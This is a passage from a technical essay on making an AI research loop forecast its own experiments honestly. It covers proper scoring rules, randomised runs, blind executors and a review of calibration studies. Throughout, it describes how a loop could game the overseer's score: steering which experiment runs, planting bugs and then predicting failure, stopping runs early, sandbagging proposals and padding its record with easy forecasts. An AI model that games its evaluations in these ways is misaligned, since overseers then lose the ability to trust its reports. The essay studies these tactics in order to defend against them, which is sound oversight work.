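Σ wᵢ × (Sᵢ / wᵢ) = Σ Sᵢ.

The chances cancel, so the loop can't gain by changing which experiment runs. Its best strategy is to make each forecast as accurate as possible, as if every candidate were going to run. In the example, suppose the candidate with the higher forecast runs 90% of the time and the other runs 10%.

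| How the overseer runs and scores | Honest forecasts | A given 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the higher forecast, plain Brier score | 0.250 | 0.048 |
| Run it 90% of the time, plain Brier score | 0.230 | 0.092 |
| Run it 90% of the time, divide by the chance | 0.298 | 0.538 |

Random runs alone don't remove the incentive to lie. In the middle row, lying is still the better strategy because the false forecast is scored only one time in ten.

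Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant prefers, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by grading each question at least some of the time and giving more weight to the ones graded rarely.

They also prove that every candidate experiment needs some chance of running. If two forecasters disagree only about an experiment that can never run, any given set of forecasts has the same expected score for both, so no score can make both report what they believe.

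The loop doesn't need the exact chance of each experiment being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters need only trust that every option has some chance. The overseer can even set the chances after reading the forecasts, as long as a random number generator outside the loop's control makes the draw.

### The price of random runs

Choosing at random uses some runs on experiments that probably won't work. In the example, the average chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.455, and over 700 runs about 70 go to the candidate the loop rated lower. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects to this inefficiency, which makes random choice impractical in some settings. For example, a lender won't give loans to people it expects to default just to check a forecast. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*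 (2021) argues that a lender can sometimes avoid random choices if the people reporting don't yet know whose loans their reports will affect.

The weights also make the score noisy. An experiment with a 0.1 chance of running has a weight of 10. If B runs and succeeds after a forecast of 0.05, its Brier score of 0.90 becomes 9.0, about thirty times the average total for a turn. The overseer would need about ten times as many turns to measure the expected total as precisely as it could by running both candidates every turn. If there are five candidates and four of them split the 10% equally, each of those four has a weight of 40.

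*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that people often can't bring themselves to commit to a bad option and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each one. These objections matter less for a research loop, because software can choose at random with known probabilities and a bad five-minute training run does no lasting harm.

Unlike most decision makers, the overseer of a research loop can also try both options, by restoring the code and running a second experiment from the same starting point. The overseer could always run the loop's favourite and, one time in ten at random, run the other candidate too. If the favourite's score has a weight of 1 and the other's has a weight of 10, the expected total is the same as if both experiments were always run. This adds 10% to the number of runs but never displaces the loop's first choice.

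An overseer who only wants to check calibration can use the extra runs without weighting them. Suppose the loop that gave 0.2 to changes with a 30% chance of success has one such candidate at each turn. Then 700 turns would produce outcomes for about 70 of these candidates. About 21 would succeed, compared with the 14 implied by the forecasts, which gives a Z of 2.1 on the calibration test.

Neither version accounts for how one experiment affects later ones. If A succeeds, the loop builds on it, and the next candidates differ from those it would have had after running B. A loop that planned several experiments ahead could still steer towards code whose results are easy to predict. Chen and colleagues exclude such planning by studying forecasters who care only about the score for their current forecast.

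### Scores that don't need random runs

Rewarding success as well as accuracy can also remove the loop's incentive to lie. Suppose the loop earns 1 point for a success and loses its Brier score. If it honestly forecasts a success probability of q, its expected score is q − q(1 − q) = q². That is 0.25 for experiment A and only 0.0025 for B, so the loop does best by forecasting honestly for A and letting A run.

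Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why such a score works in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They study an expert whose recommendation the decision maker always follows, and show that a safe score must act like selling the expert shares in the project. An expert with shares wants the project to succeed, and the number it buys at the posted prices reveals how much it expects them to pay out. However, a safe score can strictly reward the expert's honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option. That is enough when the project either succeeds or fails, because the expected value is then the probability of success. If the overseer cares about the size of the gain, the score can elicit the average gain the loop expects, but not how uncertain the loop is about the gain.

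The combined score is no use to an auditor, because a mediocre forecaster with good ideas could beat an excellent forecaster with poor ones. It also gives almost no information about the candidates that didn't run, since the loop could give B any forecast below A's without affecting the score.

Hudson's solution is to have two forecasters compete. Each is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's, and the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose the loop gives experiment A a probability of 0.01 and a fresh copy of its model gives it 0.5. A still runs because the decision maker uses the copy's forecast, and the loop's expected Brier score is 0.24 worse than the copy's. If both forecast honestly, the expected difference is zero whichever experiment runs, so neither gains by steering the choice.

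Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A loop and its fresh copy will often disagree, because only the loop has read its notes. If the loop's beliefs are right, it would gain by choosing whichever experiment the copy misjudges most, even if that experiment is unlikely to improve anything.

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for easy questions. An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which measures only how hard the outcome is to predict. If the overseer runs each experiment at least twice, the results give an unbiased estimate of this amount, which the overseer can subtract from the score. This works well for a weighted coin, where honest forecasts then have an expected score of zero whatever the coin's bias.

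Subtracting an estimate of run-to-run variation works less well for research. When the loop forecasts 0.5 for a new optimiser, it usually doesn't know whether the optimiser is better, rather than expecting it to be better in half of the runs. If two runs of the same code nearly always give the same answer, the estimate to subtract is close to zero, and A still receives a penalty of about 0.25. Random runs avoid this problem because the probability in the formula comes from the overseer's draw.

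### When the loop can affect the outcome

Weighting the scores assumes that the loop influences which experiment runs but not how it turns out. A loop that writes the code can influence both. Suppose a change has a 0.5 chance of working. The loop could forecast 0 and put a bug in the script, and its Brier score would be 0 instead of the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 0.5. The hash in the locked entry prevents the loop from adding the bug after it forecasts, but the loop could still write the bug first and then predict failure.

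Early stopping is harder to police. Abandoned runs count as failures, so a loop can improve its Brier score by stopping a run it forecast would probably fail, and this looks like a sensible decision to save compute. After a calibrated forecast of 0.05, the expected score is 0.0475 if the run finishes and 0.0025 if the loop stops it. The overseer could fix a stopping rule in advance, or let a random tenth of the stopped runs finish on a separate machine. If several of those beat the best score, the loop has been stopping runs too early, whatever the reason.

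A forecast can also change the outcome without any sabotage. A scheduler might give more compute to promising changes, or a coding agent might make fewer attempts to fix a change that it expects to fail. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all *fixed points*, meaning that each would match the probability of a bank run once the forecast is public.

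When a forecast affects the outcome, proper scores generally don't lead the forecaster to a fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of success. Suppose a change has a 30% chance of working if the loop forecasts 0.3, and each 0.1 reduction in the forecast lowers that chance by 3 percentage points because the coding agent tries less hard. An honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. With a forecast of 0.15, the chance falls to 25.5% and the expected score improves to 0.201. The score rewards a forecast that is 0.105 too low, and the lower forecast makes the change less likely to work. If each 0.1 reduction lowered the chance by 5 points instead, the best forecast would be 0, and the change would work 15% of the time.

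Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the example, that limit is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is exactly the loop's error. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the forecasts missed by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the resulting ones.

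They also show that special scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, the rules are impractical because they penalize a small mistake at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistake at others, so a forecaster would have little reason to be careful over part of the probability range.

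A better approach is to remove the forecast's influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues do this by conditioning forecasts on whatever carries that influence. For example, a public forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead to social distancing, which prevents the cases and makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts for cases with and without distancing can both be right. The equivalent for a research loop is to forecast the result of one exact script, run on a fixed budget by a process that never reads the forecast.

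### An executor that doesn't see the forecast

Forecasting from a written proposal, rather than a finished script, tests whether the loop can judge an idea before anyone has written the code. A separate agent, the *executor*, can then implement the proposal without seeing the forecast. In Kanke's experiments, the executors also didn't see the proposer's ranking or the name of the model that made the proposal, and every proposal had the same limits on time and computing power.

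The forecast's score then also depends on how good the executor is. Kanke used two models as executors, and auditors judged 18% of one model's experiments unsound and 3% of the other's. A loop might make a good forecast about an idea and lose points because the executor implemented something else. The locked entry should therefore include the executor's version, and the overseer shouldn't change that version halfway through a record.

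A separate executor also takes time. Kanke's executor took an average of about 16 minutes per experiment, three times as long as one of Karpathy's training runs. For a fast loop, sending a random tenth of the proposals to an executor and comparing the results with the loop's own would be enough. If changes that the loop gave a 5% chance of working succeed 5% of the time when the loop implements them but 20% of the time when the executor does, someone should read the loop's code.

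The loop could sabotage its own proposal by specifying a learning rate so high that training is sure to fail, and a faithful executor would use it. Scoring success as well as accuracy discourages this sabotage, because the expected total q² gets worse as the chance of success falls. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Shi and colleagues with a similar aim, for experts who can affect the outcomes they predict. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

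But rewarding success doesn't make forecasts accurate when they affect how hard others work. In the example where the coding agent tries harder after a high forecast, the combined score would lead the loop to forecast a 52.5% chance of success for a change that would then have a 37% chance of working.

### Padding the record with easy forecasts

A loop that chooses its own proposals can avoid hard questions. For example, it could take the 40 forecasts of 0.7, of which 20 came true, and add 160 proposals so bad that they are sure to fail, each with a forecast of 0.01.

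| | 40 forecasts | With 160 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's Brier score | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| Constant forecast at the success rate | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Calibration test (Z) | −2.76 | −3.04 |

The loop used to be 16% worse than the constant forecast and is now 35% better, although it is no better at predicting the changes that matter. The padding counts as discrimination because the loop's forecasts now separate hopeless changes from the rest. It barely affects the calibration test, because forecasts near zero contribute almost nothing to that test. Random runs and weights don't prevent padding, because they ensure honest forecasts for the candidates on the loop's list but don't control which candidates go on it.

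Padding can be unintentional. Kanke's agents set their own success thresholds, and the share of experiments that passed ranged from 20% for one model's proposals to 55% for another's. That difference alone makes the models' raw Brier scores hard to compare.

With a *fixed question set*, the overseer writes the proposals, the loop forecasts all of them, and all of them run. Fifty questions at five minutes each would take about four hours. Every loop gets the same questions, so their Brier scores are directly comparable, and the loop can't pad the set. But the set tests how well a loop judges other people's ideas, which may differ from how well it judges its own. The overseer also has to replace the questions once their outcomes appear in the loop's notes. Fifty forecasts are enough to detect only large errors.

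Requiring a forecast for every proposal takes fewer resources and keeps the questions relevant. It also prevents the loop from forecasting only when its confidence is high. If the overseer also runs some proposals chosen at random, every forecast has some chance of getting an outcome. The loop can still pad its record with easy predictions, because it writes the proposals.

Weighting by stakes makes more important forecasts count more, for example in proportion to how long the run takes. This helps when a serious experiment takes a day and a trivial one takes a minute. In Karpathy's loop every run takes five minutes, so the weights would all be equal. The overseer must fix each weight before the run, without looking at the loop's forecast. Weighting by the improvement an experiment actually produced makes the score improper. If successes counted four times as much as failures, a loop that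 believed a change had a 0.2 chance of working would get its best expected score by forecasting 0.5.

The weight could instead come from a fresh copy of the model. If the copy forecasts a probability b for a change, a weight of b(1 − b) would be 0.25 when b is 0.5 and about 0.01 when b is 0.01. In the padded record, if the copy forecast 0.5 for each of the original 40 changes and 0.01 for each padding change, the loop's weighted average would be 0.25, much closer to the original 0.29 than to the unweighted 0.058. However, a proposal also gets little weight when the copy is confidently wrong, which is where the loop's own experience would be most valuable.

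Adding up the differences between the loop's scores and the copy's avoids that drawback, provided the overseer reports the total and not the average. On the original 40 changes, the loop scores 1.6 worse in total than a copy that forecasts 0.5 for each. If both forecast 0.01 for each of the 160 padding proposals, the gap stays at 1.6. If the copy forecasts 0.05 for each and the loop correctly forecasts 0, the gap shrinks by only 0.4, to 1.2.

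The loop could still inflate this total by proposing experiments it had already run. It could look up the result in its notes while the copy had to guess, so each repeat could add 0.25 to the total. The overseer should therefore give the copy the results of any earlier run of the same script, or leave repeats out of the total.

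## How well research agents forecast their own experiments

Random runs and separate executors are worth using only if agents' forecasts contain some information. Several 2026 studies tested whether they do, but none followed one loop over a long run with locked probabilities and a proper score, so each answers only part of the question.

### Ranges that missed on the optimistic side

Of these studies, only Smith's had an agent forecast its own results while working in a loop. Smith compared ten versions of the loop, most with some part of the scientific method removed, and ran each version ten times for about 15 evaluated programs. All versions used GLM-4.7. In five of them, the agent had to record a predicted range for its next program's score before writing the code.

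| Version of the loop | Scores inside the range | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 49% | 0.803 |
| Full method with a compulsory worksheet | 56% | 0.818 |
| Only an overall score as feedback | 59% | 0.843 |
| No lasting notes on causes | 61% | 0.861 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 32% | 0.857 |

The agent never stated how often a range should contain the result, so these hit rates can't show whether the ranges were too narrow. A hit rate also isn't a proper score. The direction of the misses is better evidence. In four of the five versions, most misses were below the range, which means the programs did worse than the agent expected. If the ranges had been equally likely to miss on either side, the misses would have split about evenly whatever hit rate the agent had in mind, but this happened only in the worksheet version.

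Some of this optimism may come from the timing of the forecast. The agent gave its range before the code existed, so a good idea with a bug in it counted as a miss. A locked entry requires the agent to finish the script before forecasting, which gives the agent a chance to check for bugs first.

The agent's calibration didn't improve during the runs. Each run was short, but the five versions together produced roughly 750 forecasts, enough to detect a large improvement.

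Smith found that removing the agent's predictions did not detectably lower its scores. The version without them reached an average best score of 0.848, compared with 0.803 for the full method. Smith calculates that a comparison of two versions could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, so the gap isn't good evidence that predicting does harm. The result does make a large benefit unlikely, at least for this model and task. The version without predictions also lacked the agent's notes on obstacles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions.

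Ning and colleagues asked for 80% intervals and graded them with the interval score, a proper scoring rule. The intervals from the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro contained 46% to 54% of the results for their 144 changes to models for tabular data, depending on what else was in the prompt. If the forecast errors were normally distributed, intervals that contain half of the results would have to be about 1.9 times as wide to contain 80%.

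When the prompt included an explanation of the planned change, the intervals were 21% wider on average, but their coverage fell from 51% to 49%. The intervals probably widened for the wrong experiments.

Coverage was only 24% to 31% for changes that moved the metric by at least 0.01, but even perfectly calibrated intervals would do worse on this subset than overall, because selecting experiments with large outcomes also selects the surprising ones. A claim that models are too cautious about their own ideas rests on the same kind of selection.

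### Do models underestimate the effects of their ideas?

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well models predict the size of a change in score. Three models proposed and implemented changes to one middling solution from each of eight past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Of the 288 proposed changes, 269 gave usable results.

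Five models then predicted the new score for every idea. They received the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code edits. The researchers expressed every predicted and actual change in standard deviations of the actual changes on that task, so they could combine results from the eight tasks.

They fitted a straight line to the predictions as a function of the outcomes. The line's R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the outcomes explain. Its slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the outcome is one unit higher. The fourth column below isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the two before it.

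| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on predictions | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

Every slope in the third column is below 1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. For Opus 5.5, an actual gain of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a predicted gain of about 1.2.

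But an unbiased forecaster would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent predicts a gain of 1 for half of its ideas and a loss of 1 for the other half, and luck then adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The ideas with a predicted gain of 1 end up at 2 or 0, an average of 1, so the predictions are as good as they could be without knowing which ideas would be lucky. If we look only at the ideas that gained 2, though, the agent seems to have underestimated them by half, because it predicted a gain of 1 for each.

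An overseer who has a prediction but no outcome yet needs the line fitted the other way round, with outcomes as a function of predictions. Writing P for the prediction and Y for the outcome, the two slopes are

Cov(P, Y) / Var(Y) and Cov(P, Y) / Var(P),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. Their product is Cov(P, Y)² / (Var(P) Var(Y)), which is R². Dividing R² by the published slope therefore gives the other slope. For Opus 5.5, that is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain was about 0.8 on average, so the outcomes were smaller than predicted.

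For an unbiased forecaster, the slope of outcomes on predictions is 1, so the slope of predictions on outcomes equals R². In the example with the lucky ideas, that slope and R² are both 0.5. All five models have published slopes above their R², which means their predictions were too extreme. Noise in the training runs doesn't change this conclusion, because it doesn't bias the slope of outcomes on predictions, which is the one an overseer needs. It does make outcomes vary more, which lowers the slope of predictions on outcomes that Bansal and colleagues fitted.

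Models rarely foresee the full size of a breakthrough, but the gains they predict are still too large on average, so correcting a forecast means shrinking the predicted gain. Multiplying Opus's predictions by 0.8 would reduce its average squared error only slightly, because most of that error comes from not knowing which ideas will work. The error would fall from about 54% to about 51% of the error from predicting the average change every time.

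These slopes also cover ideas that a loop wouldn't normally propose, because half the ideas were meant to make things worse. A loop that runs only its most promising ideas might need a different correction.

R² isn't a proper score, because an agent could multiply all its predictions by ten and keep the same R². But it does measure how well the predictions separate good ideas from bad ones. Under a simple model with normally distributed errors, the idea that Opus ranks first should deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3.

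The models also showed skill at predicting whether a change would improve or worsen the score. Always guessing "worse" would have been right at most about 57% of the time, judging by how often each model's ideas improved the score. The models still made large mistakes. For a program that identifies dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the starting penalty on large weights ten times stronger, as a change that would worsen the score. Opus predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

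Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. An overseer shouldn't assume that a model with a good record on one metric will forecast another metric well.

The models didn't favour their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). However, the models weren't told who had written each idea. The test therefore rules out a large preference for a familiar style, but an agent could still be overly optimistic about an approach it has worked on all night.

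Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and used small problems, so they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done.

### Probabilities for 415 registered experiments

Kanke collected probabilities and had a separate executor attempt every experiment, not only those the agent ranked highly. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. For each paper in each setup, the model proposed five small experiments with registered pass thresholds and gave the probability that each would pass. The model's provider refused the requests from one single-researcher run, which left 415 experiments, of which 412 produced a result.

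The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. A constant forecast based on the pass rate for the other six papers scored 0.240, so the agents did about 20% better.

A fresh copy of the same model forecast the experiments' results almost as well as the agent. It saw the paper and the registered plans, but none of the agent's literature searches, code reading or reasoning. The agent's Brier score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agent's own research improved its forecasts. The interval includes no benefit, but it also includes a benefit of 0.021, which would be almost half of the agents' advantage over the base rate.

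Kanke points out that each plan had to be complete enough for a separate executor to follow, so the fresh copy may have received most of what the agent knew. The agents also made their forecasts before seeing any results from their own experiments, so the comparison tested what an agent gains from reading and provides little evidence about what a loop gains from experience.

The average forecast of all six models, each reading only the paper and the plans, scored 0.179. GPT-6 Astra alone, reading the same material, also scored 0.179, so one good outside forecaster provided most of the benefit of a panel.

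The models' experiments passed at very different rates, so the last column gives the score each model would get by always forecasting its own pass rate.

| Model that proposed the experiments | Passed | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy | Constant at the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
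| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

GPT-6 Astra did 25% better than the constant forecast and Opus 5.5 did 20% better, so Astra's large lead over Opus shrinks on this measure. GPT-6 Luna did 22% worse than the constant forecast, though nobody knew the pass rates beforehand.

Pass rates depended heavily on the kind of test. In some experiments, the agent compared a single estimate with its threshold, and 96 of the 213 that the auditors judged sound passed (45%). In others, the agent required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, which is harder, and 28 of 125 passed (22%). Forecasting each kind's pass rate every time would score 0.25 on the first kind and 0.17 on the second, a gap larger than the agents' advantage over the base rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol registered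 nearly all the tests of the second kind, so some of the difference in pass rates may come from their choice of experiments.

The Brier score is proper for each experiment once the agent has fixed its threshold, but it doesn't reward the agent for choosing a sensible threshold. Passing also isn't the same as supporting the hypothesis. Model reviewers found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed. In half of the sound experiments that didn't pass, they still found the evidence informative, usually because it suggested the hypothesis was wrong.

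### Explanations that made forecasts agree

Kanke's fresh copies lacked the agent's reasoning. Ning and colleagues tested more directly whether such reasoning helps by comparing forecasts made with and without an explanation for each of 336 planned experiments in three settings. As a further control, they gave the forecaster an explanation written for a different experiment. The forecaster made two independent forecasts with each prompt.

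The table shows the results for 72 experiments on predicting whether molecules are toxic. DeepSeek V4 Flash later repeated the forecasts with the same explanations.

| Forecaster | Prompt | Gap between the two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| V4 Pro | With its explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| V4 Pro | With another experiment's explanation | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |
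| V4 Flash | Description only | 0.0070 | 0.0182 |
| V4 Flash | With its explanation | 0.0028 | 0.0202 |
| V4 Flash | With another experiment's explanation | 0.0029 | 0.0201 |

With an explanation, V4 Pro's repeated forecasts were 64.5% closer together but hardly more accurate. V4 Flash's forecasts also moved closer together, but their average error rose by 11%. An explanation from another experiment brought the forecasts almost as close together. That experiment tested the same kind of change on the same task with a different random seed, so its explanation was often nearly right, but this doesn't explain why neither explanation made the forecasts much more accurate.

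One likely reason is that the explanations contained numbers. If an explanation gives an expected gain of about 0.02, both forecasts will move towards 0.02, whether or not that is a good estimate. A follow-up test gave weak evidence for this effect.

These results are a warning against treating agreement between repeated experiment forecasts as a sign of confidence. Another warning is Ji and Ding's finding that a judge became more consistent while its accuracy fell.

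The forecaster could use accurate explanations. In a control test with 40 artificial tasks, the researchers wrote notes that described the underlying pattern as linear or curved. The shape of the pattern largely determined whether the planned change would help. V4 Flash's average error fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8 with a true note and rose to 8.2 with a false one. The agents' own explanations apparently didn't contain information that useful. For the tabular data, 78 of the 144 structured summaries of these explanations were empty, but giving the forecaster the full text didn't produce a detectable gain either.

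Ning and colleagues preregistered criteria for success and harm. The main test in the first setting was inconclusive, and the results in the other two didn't meet the criteria. The study therefore didn't confirm that the explanations improve accuracy, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a small gain.

### Past results helped more than extra thought

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. They had Claude Opus 5 predict the gain from experiments it hadn't seen, with or without a list of past changes and their results.

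The table shows what happened when the past results came from the same setting. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the experiments matches the actual order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Setting | Past results supplied | Rank correlation without and with them | Average error without and with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.029 → 0.020 bits per byte |
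| Training a text-diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.020 → 0.009 bits per byte |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 → 0.70 | 1.58 → 0.91 points |
| Teaching a model to code | 34 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 5.98 → 4.17 points |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 → 0.88 | 13.2 → 1.3 tokens per second |

Even 34 past results reduced the average error by 30%. Karpathy's loop would produce that many in about three hours.

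Past results from other settings helped in predicting the order of the experiments' effects, but helped much less in predicting their size. Across five settings for training language models, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while the average error fell by 7% and rose in one of the settings. Similar changes can have different effects when the starting code differs. For example, a method that copied the results of the most similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 from a variant of the Muon optimiser in a setting that already used Muon. The variant made the model worse by 0.036, close to the 0.035 that Opus 5 predicted without past results.

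More thinking improved forecasts much less than past results did. On the small language model, raising Opus 5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while supplying past results at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest model with past results (0.64) did slightly better than the best model without them (0.62).

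Wang and colleagues asked the model for its median estimate and scored it by absolute error. Absolute error is a fair score for a median, because a forecaster minimises its expected absolute error by reporting its median. But neither absolute error nor rank correlation measures how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. The study therefore offers good evidence that models learn from results, but no evidence about whether they become better calibrated.

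The history also listed changes and results, but not the model's earlier predictions. Nobody has shown in this setting that a loop forecasts better when its history includes the errors in its past forecasts.

### Whether agents know when to doubt themselves

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence in predictions about other people's experiments, using 405 questions based on recent results in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The main difference was that the experts were better at judging their own answers. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought answerable. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and thought the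 question answerable.

Comparing accuracy across confidence levels is a reasonable test of calibration and discrimination, although accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule. The study came out in January 2026, so the models are now old, and laboratory science may be harder to predict than a change to training code. The result is still a reason to check a loop's confidence against its outcomes before using that confidence to decide which experiments to skip.

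Newer models differ more from one another. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had nine models measure a material's thermal properties and give ranges they were 95% sure contained the true values. The material was simulated, so the researchers knew the true values exactly. Each agent could run four heating experiments of its own and fit the data with a supplied simulator. In some tasks this simulator left out some of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the material or a change in conductivity with temperature.

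On those tasks, the 95% ranges contained the truth 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for GPT-6 Astra, and between 20% and 62% for the other seven models. Wider ranges alone don't explain the two models' success. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, and its ranges were similar in width or narrower. In one case, the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported a range from 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's mistake hardly mattered, and reported 0.68 to 0.72.

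A hint to widen the ranges because the simulator might be wrong changed nothing. More reasoning helped some models. Opus's coverage rose from 62% to 97% at its second-highest reasoning setting, but it wrote about 13 times as much text. More reasoning didn't detectably improve the scores of older models or open-weight models.

Weston and colleagues also used the interval score, but to grade the agents' estimates of a material's properties rather than predictions of their next experiment. The agents did predict the result of one measurement they weren't allowed to run. On the tasks with missing physics, that result always fell within the range given by the current Claude models and Astra, even when the properties they reported were badly wrong. A record of only such predictions would have looked excellent. An overseer who wants to check what an agent has learned, and not just whether it can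 predict the next measurement, needs forecasts that would fail if the agent's explanation were wrong.

### Where the studies conflict

The five studies of machine-learning or algorithm experiments disagree in large part because they differ in what the agent had to forecast and what it knew beforehand.

| Study | Forecast | Past results available | Main measure | Proper score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
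| Smith | Range for the next program's score | Those from the same run | Share inside the range | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | New score after a change | None | R² | No |
| Kanke | Probability of passing a chosen threshold | None | Brier score | Yes, once the threshold is fixed |
| Ning and colleagues | 80% interval for a change | None | Interval score | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Median change | 34 to 536 in the same setting | Rank correlation and absolute error | Only the absolute error, for the median |

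The studies seem to disagree about whether agents are optimistic. Smith's agent usually expected better scores than it got. Bansal and colleagues describe their models as underestimating effects, but their data show that predicted changes were too large on average, which fits Smith's result better. In Kanke's study, four models gave probabilities that were too high, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. Those two models mostly registered plain thresholds, and their experiments passed more often than the others'. A model can underestimate its chance of passing a low threshold and still predict gains that are too large. Applying a correction for optimism from any of these papers to another loop would be a mistake without checking that loop's own record.

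The studies disagree more sharply about learning. Smith found no improvement in calibration within a run, while Wang and colleagues found that past results greatly improved predictions. Smith's runs were short, but the number of results can't be the whole explanation, since 34 were enough to help in one of Wang's settings. It may matter more that Wang's experiments within each setting all changed the same reference code, so old results stayed relevant, while the code in Smith's loop kept changing. The models also differed, and so did the measures. Smith checked whether the predicted ranges contained the result, while Wang checked how well predictions matched the order and size of the results. An agent could get better at ranking its ideas without getting better at judging how uncertain it is.

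The studies also differ on whether more information helps. An agent's reading helped little in Kanke's experiments, and its explanations helped little in Ning and colleagues', but past results helped a lot in Wang's. This is probably due to the kind of information. A model can often work out a plausible reason for a change from the plan alone, so writing the reason down adds little, but it can't work out how 300 earlier changes turned out. Kanke's finding that agents and fresh copies scored similarly is therefore not a reason to expect the same from a loop that has already run hundreds of experiments.

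Smith found that forecasts didn't help the search, but the agent in that loop tested each program regardless of its prediction. Wang and colleagues used predictions to choose which experiments to run, and found that they did help. When Opus 5 picked three of 16 candidates without any past results, it lost 77% less potential gain than a random choice did, on average across five settings. Giving it past results from other settings halved the remaining loss. In longer searches, with 24 experiments chosen over eight rounds, past results from the same setting increased the best final gain by 15.8%. Smith's result is evidence against making an agent write predictions that nobody uses, but it doesn't test using predictions to choose experiments.

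## Using the scores for auditing, for allocating runs or for training

A loop's forecasts can be used to choose experiments. An overseer can also use the loop's forecasting record to decide how much of its work to check, or train the loop by rewarding it for a good score. These uses require different things from the score and fail in different ways.

| Use | What the score has to establish | How it usually fails |
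|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Stated probabilities match outcomes | People extend their trust to work unlike the work they scored |
| Allocating runs | Better proposals get higher forecasts | A ranking that is good overall misses the best few proposals |
| Training | Honest forecasts pay best, and worse research never pays | The loop steers towards outcomes that are easy to predict |

### How much of the work to check

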